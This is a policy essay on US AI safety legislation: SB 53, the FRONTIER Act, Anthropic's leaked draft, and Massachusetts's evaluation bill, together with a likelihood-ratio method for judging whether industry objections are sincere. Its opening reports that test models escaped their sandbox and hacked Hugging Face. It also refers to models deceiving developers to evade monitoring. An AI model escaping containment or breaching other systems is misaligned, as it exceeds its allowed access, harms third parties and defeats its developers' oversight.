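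In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them), reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, the open-source AI company. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, but California's law did not require it to, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

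The reason seems to be in the bill's definitions. A developer has to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk only when that harm occurs. A stolen password at another company meets neither condition. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this clearly raises catastrophic risk. According to the committee, one of the changes made for opponents in 2025 limited some categories to incidents that actually caused harm, so an earlier version might have covered the breach.

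This could have happened even if everyone was sincere. In 2025 an opponent could reasonably say that companies would overwhelm the state with reports of harmless glitches. The breach is evidence that the reporting threshold was in the wrong place, and anyone who asked for that threshold should now be willing to change it.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. It wanted incidents to include conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose that organisation's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity duties throughout a model's development. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to request changes to the law.

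OpenAI, which in 2024 had objected to any state regulation of frontier models, was now asking a state to regulate more. The company could point to new evidence, since its own models had just broken into another company's systems, and Congress had still not passed a law. A less generous explanation is that OpenAI needed to repair its reputation and asking for a law was a quick way to do it.

The content of the request somewhat supports the generous explanation. The new definition would apparently have covered OpenAI's own breach, so it wasn't written to catch only competitors. But the request was narrow, dealing with the kind of incident that had just embarrassed the company, and OpenAI didn't ask California to restore the independent audits that Wiener had removed. Much better evidence would be OpenAI lobbying for the amendment when a legislator introduces it, and continuing to support it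 if others add an audit or a larger penalty.

OpenAI's national proposals changed too. The bills in Congress that it cited in 2024 seemed to put no safety duties on developers, but the federal framework it published in June 2026 contained obligations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of that framework, found that the framework described preemption in far more detail than the methods of measurement, the risk thresholds or the institutions that would carry out assessments. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

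So OpenAI has partly answered the question of which federal duties it would accept, which its 2024 letter left open. It may be natural to write preemption first, because one sentence can override state laws, while measuring a model's dangerous abilities requires years of research. But if Congress passed preemption and left the federal duties to later regulations, companies would be free of state duties at once and might not face federal ones for years.

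OpenAI has also argued that states can build a national standard by passing compatible laws. This gives OpenAI an answer for what should happen if Congress does nothing, which is a real change from its position in 2024. It would also let the company accept state laws while still objecting to a patchwork. But states could make their laws compatible by keeping them all weak, a problem that New York's amendments also raise.

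### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the June 2026 House draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. The 269-page draft would also have required audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In July, the two sponsors introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act.

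The FRONTIER Act requires outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and sets standards for those evaluators. It would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but not laws on subjects such as child safety. A company that had asked only for one strong national rule could now support a specific bill or propose changes to it.

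Anthropic had already stated its terms for federal preemption of state AI laws. In June 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed to block such laws for ten years, Amodei called the idea "too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard, in an article described in Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). A year later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough and that governments needed a larger role. It also argued that any preemption should be "surgical", and that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own new framework.

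That framework also shows that Anthropic did not keep calling prescriptive rules too early. In 2024 it guessed that they might make sense from about August 2026, and two months before then it asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. This is about as good a result as an observer can expect from a claim that it is "too early" to regulate.

### The leaked draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. A leaked draft is useful evidence because it shows what a company asks for when it doesn't expect the public to read it.

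The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The companies they evaluated could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises these terms.

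Commerce could then stop the model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt a frontier model on its own, as 陈 (2026) explains in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*. 陈 adds that no AI incident disclosed so far would have reached the threshold.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act and finds it weaker overall.

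| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators | Must meet set standards | Certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden |
| State courts and legislatures suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Not barred | Barred |
| Company security, escaped models and automated AI research | Weaker provisions | Better provisions |

Hashim's strongest criticism concerns the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The rule on payment doesn't prevent this, because even if an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result of an audit, the company could hire someone more lenient next year.

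The court procedure also drew criticism. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge might do so anyway, but a developer could argue that the law excludes that harm because it lists only the harm of blocking the model.

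Commerce could also never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. This is the hardest feature to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier positions. The company had been open to prescriptive rules later, but its draft would have required a new act of Congress to create them and barred states from writing their own.

Another part of the 2026 draft was consistent with Anthropic's 2024 letter. In the letter, Anthropic had opposed large penalties before any harm had occurred, except for imminent catastrophic risks. The draft let the government block a model in roughly those circumstances, so anyone who had read the letter could have predicted that clause.

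### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic first responded publicly by standing by the text. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the company's framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave a fuller answer, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

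Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. On preemption, he promised to revise the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that didn't limit regulation at either the state or federal level. He argued that the power to block a model is large and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power.

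Cimino defended the threshold by noting that it came from California law, though he also said it was probably time to reconsider it. The numbers do match SB 53's, but that law uses them to define the risks a company has to study and write about. Anthropic's draft uses them to define when the government may act, and it also requires the risk to be imminent. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. Under SB 53, the company would have to explain how it was handling that risk. Under the draft, the company's lawyers could argue that the risk wasn't imminent because nobody had yet been caught trying.

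He also compared the court procedure with the way the government handles urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has followed these bills closely, replied that a judge can halt an imminent workplace danger with a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wanted judges to be able to take down an AI model in the same way and hear the arguments afterwards. An amendment could resolve this disagreement. If Anthropic accepts a temporary order lasting a few days, its concern is about abuse of the power. If it refuses, it is asking for more protection than employers get in its own example.

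Anthropic had a particular reason to fear abuse of government power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models, and it could not restore them until 1 July, as Lawfare reported in October. Hashim and Mowshowitz both conclude that Anthropic was protecting itself. They are probably right, but the experience may also have taught Anthropic something about how officials misuse such powers.

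### Amodei's reply

Amodei's December post went further than Cimino's answer. He took responsibility for two mistakes, packaging the text to look like a complete bill and drafting its preemption clause too broadly. He wrote that he hadn't read the draft because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. He had read every word of SB 1047 and written much of Anthropic's letter on it himself.

This explanation is plausible, since a large company will sometimes produce a text that its chief executive wouldn't have approved. But it fits poorly with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies. Amodei also insisted that Anthropic advocates the same things in private as in public, though he admitted that it hadn't done so on preemption. The mismatch may have been an accident, but it favoured the company, and Anthropic announced the correction only after the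 draft had leaked.

He also defended the use of courts, arguing that an agency that can block models as it pleases never has to develop a rigorous process, so it may end up approving more, while an agency that has to justify its decisions to a judge becomes stricter. He acknowledged that this looks like a company defending its interests, and asked critics not to dismiss it for that reason. They shouldn't, because researchers could test the claim by comparing regulators that need a court order with regulators that don't. But the argument only supports requiring an agency to give reasons, not telling the judge to ignore the agency's expertise or forbidding the agency to write standards.

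Amodei committed Anthropic to supporting five measures: internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators inside companies who have access similar to employees', a waiting period to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and a power to delay or block models on safety grounds. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he had set out the principles in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also disclosed a delay in training.

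These commitments would burden Anthropic more than SB 53 did. A waiting period would slow its own research, and a federal minimum would leave it subject to stricter state laws, such as the one in Illinois that Amodei says it helped to pass. He says it has also pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in states including Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. The next federal bill will show whether Anthropic keeps these commitments. If the bill contains a waiting period and leaves state laws in place, Anthropic should support it even if the deadlines are tighter than it would like. If the company asks for changes, legislators can check which of the five measures would remain in the amended bill.

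## Combine the evidence into a judgement

The checks usually produce mixed results. For example, the objector's cost forecast may look too high, while an engineer's test supports its main complaint. Whether the objection is true is a separate question from whether the objector is using it to delay or weaken the rule, and each combination of answers calls for a different response.

| | The objector wants a workable rule | The objector wants delay |
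| --- | --- | --- |
| **The objection is true** | Fix the rule and expect the opposition to end | Fix the rule and expect another objection |
| **The objection is false** | Share the evidence and keep the rule | Keep the rule and its deadline |

Many pieces of evidence help answer only one of the questions. For example, a competitor's product can show that a limit is achievable, but not that the objector knew about it.

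### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation as under another. If 60 of 100 strategic objectors and 20 of 100 sincere objectors would take a particular action, the ratio for that action is 3. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help distinguish the two groups, and a ratio below 1 means it makes sincerity more likely.

An observer starts with the odds that the objector is strategic and multiplies them by the ratio for each piece of evidence. Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75 percent.

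Stated support for the goal barely changes the odds that an objector is strategic, because sincere and strategic objectors declare it about equally often. If 95 of 100 strategic objectors and 90 of 100 sincere ones declared support, the likelihood ratio would be 1.06, and a 50 percent probability that an objector is strategic would rise to 51 percent.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A paint makers' association tells a regulator that its members can't remove a toxic solvent from their paints by January. Nobody has measured how often such objections are strategic, so the regulator starts with even odds that this one is. It then learns three things.

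| Evidence | Strategic objectors who would do this | Sincere objectors who would do this | Ratio | Odds so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The largest member told investors the change would cost little | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| The association's alternative has no date and no enforcement | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 2 | 6 to 1 |
| After the regulator fixed its main complaint, it found a new one | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2.5 | 15 to 1 |

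The probability that the objection is strategic is now 94 percent. If the regulator had started with odds of 1 to 4, it would have reached 3.75 to 1, or 79 percent, so the starting odds still matter after three fairly strong pieces of evidence.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each group of objectors. Here they may not be. If an association's members disagree, they may agree only on a vague alternative, and when the regulator fixes one member's complaint, another may raise a new one. Suppose that 40 of 100 sincere objectors with a vague alternative would find a new complaint, while the figure for strategic objectors stays at 50. The third ratio then falls from 2.5 to 1.25, and the final odds fall to 7.5 to 1, or 88 percent. If the third piece of evidence were only a second news report of the first, its ratio would be 1 and the regulator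 should ignore it.

Evidence that favours the objector has to count too. If the largest member's statements to investors had matched what the association told the regulator, the ratio would have been 70 to 90, or 0.78. That is a small change, but a regulator who counts mismatches and ignores matches will end up suspecting every objector.

The probability that the objection is true needs a separate calculation. Judging from the record of workplace rules, such a claim starts with roughly a one in four chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose an independent laboratory now tests every known substitute for the solvent and they all fail. If this would happen in 60 of 100 cases where the claim is true and 10 of 100 where it is false, the result is six times as likely when the claim is true. Multiplying the starting odds by 6 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67 percent.

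So the association is probably stalling, but its objection is probably true. The regulator should take the laboratory's result seriously and give little weight to claims that rest only on the association's word.

Real ratios are mostly guesses, so a result of 88 percent shouldn't be treated as a measurement. The calculation is more useful for finding which guess matters most. Two people can write down their ratios separately and compare them. If they disagree about one piece of evidence and that disagreement would change the decision, they know what to investigate next.

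### The Massachusetts evaluation bill

A dispute in Massachusetts shows how this works before anyone knows the answer. In July 2026 the state Senate passed an economic development bill that included rules for large AI developers. The House version has no such rules. A committee from both chambers has been negotiating since 30 July, and the bill will die if its members don't agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

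The disputed part is an amendment, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), which would require developers to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of their models and update it every 180 days. At least every 120 days, developers would also have to hire outside evaluators to assess those risks themselves and state whether they disagree with the developer's report. The evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and would publish their findings with limited redactions. The developer could pay them, but the payment couldn't depend on the result.

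The rules would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and carry fines of up to $3 million, according to *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The state couldn't use the findings to halt development, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026).

Anthropic supports the proposal and calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google oppose it. OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois, which requires a yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety guidelines and make the required disclosures. An outsider can already partly check each of the four main claims OpenAI and Google make.

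**The evaluations will slow the release of protective models.** OpenAI warns of delays to cybersecurity models that could guard against the risks lawmakers fear. The amendment doesn't require a release to wait for an evaluation, but evaluations could still cause delays indirectly, because evaluators would take up the safety staff's time. Donnie Fowler of OpenAI told Ryan that the Illinois audit resembles an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. Legislators should ask him to estimate the delay in days.

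**Different state laws cause confusion.** Massachusetts would require a yearly compliance audit similar to the one in Illinois, as well as the evaluations. A company could therefore obey both laws, so Fowler's comparison amounts to a complaint that Massachusetts would require more. OpenAI could show a conflict by naming something that one state requires and the other forbids.

**Federal experts should do this work.** In July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, supported independent audits but argued that states shouldn't have to conduct "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could do better (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He didn't mention Massachusetts, where private evaluators would do the reviews and the attorney general would set their qualification standards. But he has a point about access to classified information,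 which a private evaluator may need to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Google objects that **no testing standards exist**, which would leave test results and companies' compliance uncertain, according to *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. The free-market Cato Institute similarly argued in *Testimony re bills related artificial intelligence algorithms*, on earlier Massachusetts bills, that criteria for evaluating AI go out of date almost as soon as they are introduced.

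Google is largely right about the results. The attorney general would have up to a year after the act takes effect to publish standards, but evaluations could begin in January 2027. The standards would cover who may evaluate a model, not how to test it. Google's worry about compliance is weaker, because no model would have to pass a test. A company would comply by hiring a qualified evaluator, giving it access and publishing a link to its report.

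The start date also needs fixing, which would take one more sentence in the bill. The duty to hire evaluators would begin on 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. If the bill passes just before the session ends, companies that are already large enough won't know whether they get the 180 days.

### What nobody can check yet

Nobody knows whether there are enough good evaluators. An evaluation every 120 days means about three a year for each developer, so ten developers would need about 30 a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so capacity is growing. But METR also reported two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached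 no sensitive information, but the incidents show that giving outsiders access to a company's best models is risky.

Later evidence could settle much of the dispute if the bill passes.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations delay protective models | Dated records show finished models waiting because of evaluation work | Several rounds pass and no release waits |
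| Lack of standards makes results unreliable | Two qualified evaluators study the same model and reach opposite conclusions | They agree on the main risks |
| Outside evaluators improve safety (Anthropic) | They find serious risks that the company's own report missed, and the company fixes them | They rarely add anything, even when later incidents reveal problems |

The first row will be hard to test because companies usually release a model in every state at once, which leaves no comparison group. The records therefore have to start before the first evaluation.

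### Who is stalling in Massachusetts?

The public evidence about OpenAI's motive is mixed. The company offers a specific alternative that is already law in Illinois, which suggests that it accepts some regulation, but the alternative removes the disputed duty, as a company trying to weaken the rule would probably want. Three weeks after its letters to Massachusetts, OpenAI endorsed California's SB 813, which *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) describes as requiring independent AI risk assessments.

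Ratios of 0.7, 1.5 and 0.8 would be defensible guesses for these three facts. Their product is 0.84, which would turn even odds that OpenAI is stalling into a probability of 46 percent. The three facts may also reflect a single lobbying strategy, which would make them even weaker evidence. Legislators could learn more by asking OpenAI why it accepts independent assessments in California but argues in Massachusetts that they should be a federal matter.

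For Google, the only public evidence is one reason reported second-hand, so there is no good basis for moving from the starting odds.

A rule's supporters need the same scrutiny as its opponents. Anthropic is already giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so the rule would probably be less of a burden for Anthropic than for a rival that keeps evaluators out. The federal draft that Anthropic gave congressional offices would also have overridden a law like this one. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill may still be sincere, but that support doesn't show that the evaluations would work.

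Voters' views don't settle the technical claims either. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports a poll in which most voters wanted Massachusetts to lead on AI safety standards instead of waiting for others. Their support is a good reason for legislators to act, but voters can't know how long an evaluation takes.

### Does the "corporate playbook" predict anything?

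In *The Corporate Playbook* (2025), Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, argues against the common shortcut of concluding that an objector must be stalling because it uses the same tactics as tobacco companies. He writes that the tactics public health researchers have described are ones almost anyone in politics would use.

His first complaint is that the research has no control group. He looked at 35 papers on the political activity of "unhealthy" industries and found that none compared those industries with a harmless one. When researchers widened their search to other industries, including medicines and baby formula, they found most of the same tactics.

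He also applied one of the researchers' own lists, of six tobacco strategies, to the campaign for England's 2007 smoking ban. The campaigners had lobbied, commissioned research, built a coalition, threatened legal action and tried to split their opponents. By his count, they used five of the six.

Finally, he argues that the playbook can't predict who will win, because industries use the same tactics when they win and when they lose. He criticises an Australian study in which researchers read five alcohol industry submissions on warning labels and concluded that governments were beholden to the industry, without examining the other 87 submissions or the government's reasons.

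If nearly all objectors lobby and build coalitions, the likelihood ratio for those tactics is close to 1, just as it is for stated support for the goal. An observer who counts ten such tactics still learns almost nothing about motive.

But Snowdon goes too far when he concludes that the two sides' tactics barely differ. He shows that campaigners used most of the listed tactics at least once, but a ratio depends on how often each side uses a tactic. His categories are also so broad that "commissioning research" covers both a published study with a named funder and a secret one that the funder withholds if it dislikes the result, which would have very different ratios.

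Supporters of the Policy Dystopia Model can also reply that it was meant to describe the tobacco industry's arguments and techniques, not to forecast votes. A regulator who expects a warning about illicit trade can start collecting data on smuggling in advance. Snowdon would answer that anyone could have predicted the warning without a model, which is probably true for a tobacco tax. The model is more useful for less familiar techniques, such as paying an apparently independent group to speak.

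Snowdon himself accepts that the tobacco companies' real scandal was hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Both sides therefore accept that evidence of concealment matters, and it is much stronger evidence than a resemblance in tactics.

Tobacco companies, including British American Tobacco, have funded the Institute of Economic Affairs, which doesn't publish a full list of its donors. Snowdon's paper lists no funders. A reader has reason to check whether he chose his examples fairly, but the missing control group is a flaw that anyone can confirm by reading the studies.

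### What a count of capture can show

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve it instead of the public. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or contentious readings of laws such as those on privacy and copyright. Companies and governments most often justified this conduct by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest is at stake.

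The count shows that reporters have documented many kinds of influence. It also shows which arguments tend to accompany them and gives regulators things to look for, such as private meetings or officials who later take jobs in the industry.

It can't show how often capture happens. The 249 instances are of mechanisms that can lead to capture, but a company can lobby hard and still lose. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to measure the extent of capture, yet they call it an emergency. They may be right, but that conclusion needs other evidence, such as comparisons of draft laws with what companies asked for.

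The count also can't show that a particular objection is false or insincere. A company that believes a rule will stifle innovation uses the same words as one that is stalling. To find the ratio, researchers would have to code objections from both kinds of company, or at least from groups with nothing to sell. Snowdon wanted the tobacco researchers to include such a control group.

The best defence of the study is that much influence never reaches the news. A private phone call that gets a clause removed leaves no article to code, so there could be more influence than any count of reports suggests. That is a good reason to require disclosure of lobbying meetings, but it isn't evidence against a company about which nobody has found anything.

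### The cost of each mistake

A regulator who ignores a true objection produces a bad rule, like the one that made refiners pay for not buying a fuel that didn't exist. Accepting a false objection prolongs the harm the rule was meant to stop, and the people harmed usually take no part in the negotiations.

The probability that an objection is true therefore isn't enough to decide what to do. Return to the paint makers, whose objection had a 67 percent chance of being true, and suppose (again with invented numbers) that:

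- keeping the January deadline when the objection is true closes factories, at a cost of $30 million
- granting a year's delay when the objection is false costs $90 million in illness.

Keeping the deadline has an expected cost of $20 million (two-thirds of $30 million), while granting the delay has an expected cost of $30 million (one-third of $90 million). The regulator should therefore keep the deadline, even though the objection is probably true. With these costs, a delay is worthwhile only if the objection is more than 75 percent likely to be true.

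The first cost estimate often comes from the objector, so it may be too high. Weighing illness against factory closures requires a value judgement, and a regulator should explain how it made it. Irreversible losses on either side deserve extra weight, since a closed factory may never reopen and a cancer may be incurable.

The regulator often has a better choice than yes or no. It could make the paint makers cut the solvent by half in January and remove the rest a year later, unless an independent test in June shows that no substitute works. If this costs $5 million when the objection is true and $20 million when it is false, the expected cost is $10 million, half the expected cost of keeping the original deadline.

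**Phased deadlines** work best when some companies or uses can comply sooner than others. Early phases also produce evidence about later ones. Opponents may use the extra time to lobby for cancelling the last phase, so the law should set that phase's date from the start.

Pilots test a requirement on a small scale. The regulator should choose the participants, because an industry could volunteer the sites where the requirement is most likely to fail. A pilot also shouldn't delay the parts of a rule that nobody disputes.

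**Review dates** let a regulator correct either mistake. A review is more useful if the regulator specifies in advance what evidence it will examine, who will collect it and what happens if nobody reaches a decision. A strategic objector gains by stalling the review if its exemption continues by default, but has a reason to produce its evidence on time if the exemption expires.

The Massachusetts negotiators could use all three. They could start with the yearly audits and risk reports, since OpenAI already accepts audits like those in Illinois. They could run the first round of evaluations as a pilot, with two evaluators examining the same model to test Google's objection. Legislators could state in the text that no release has to wait for an evaluation, and review the 120-day interval after a year using the developers' dated release records. If OpenAI still opposed the evaluations after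 those changes, it would have to explain what else was wrong with them.
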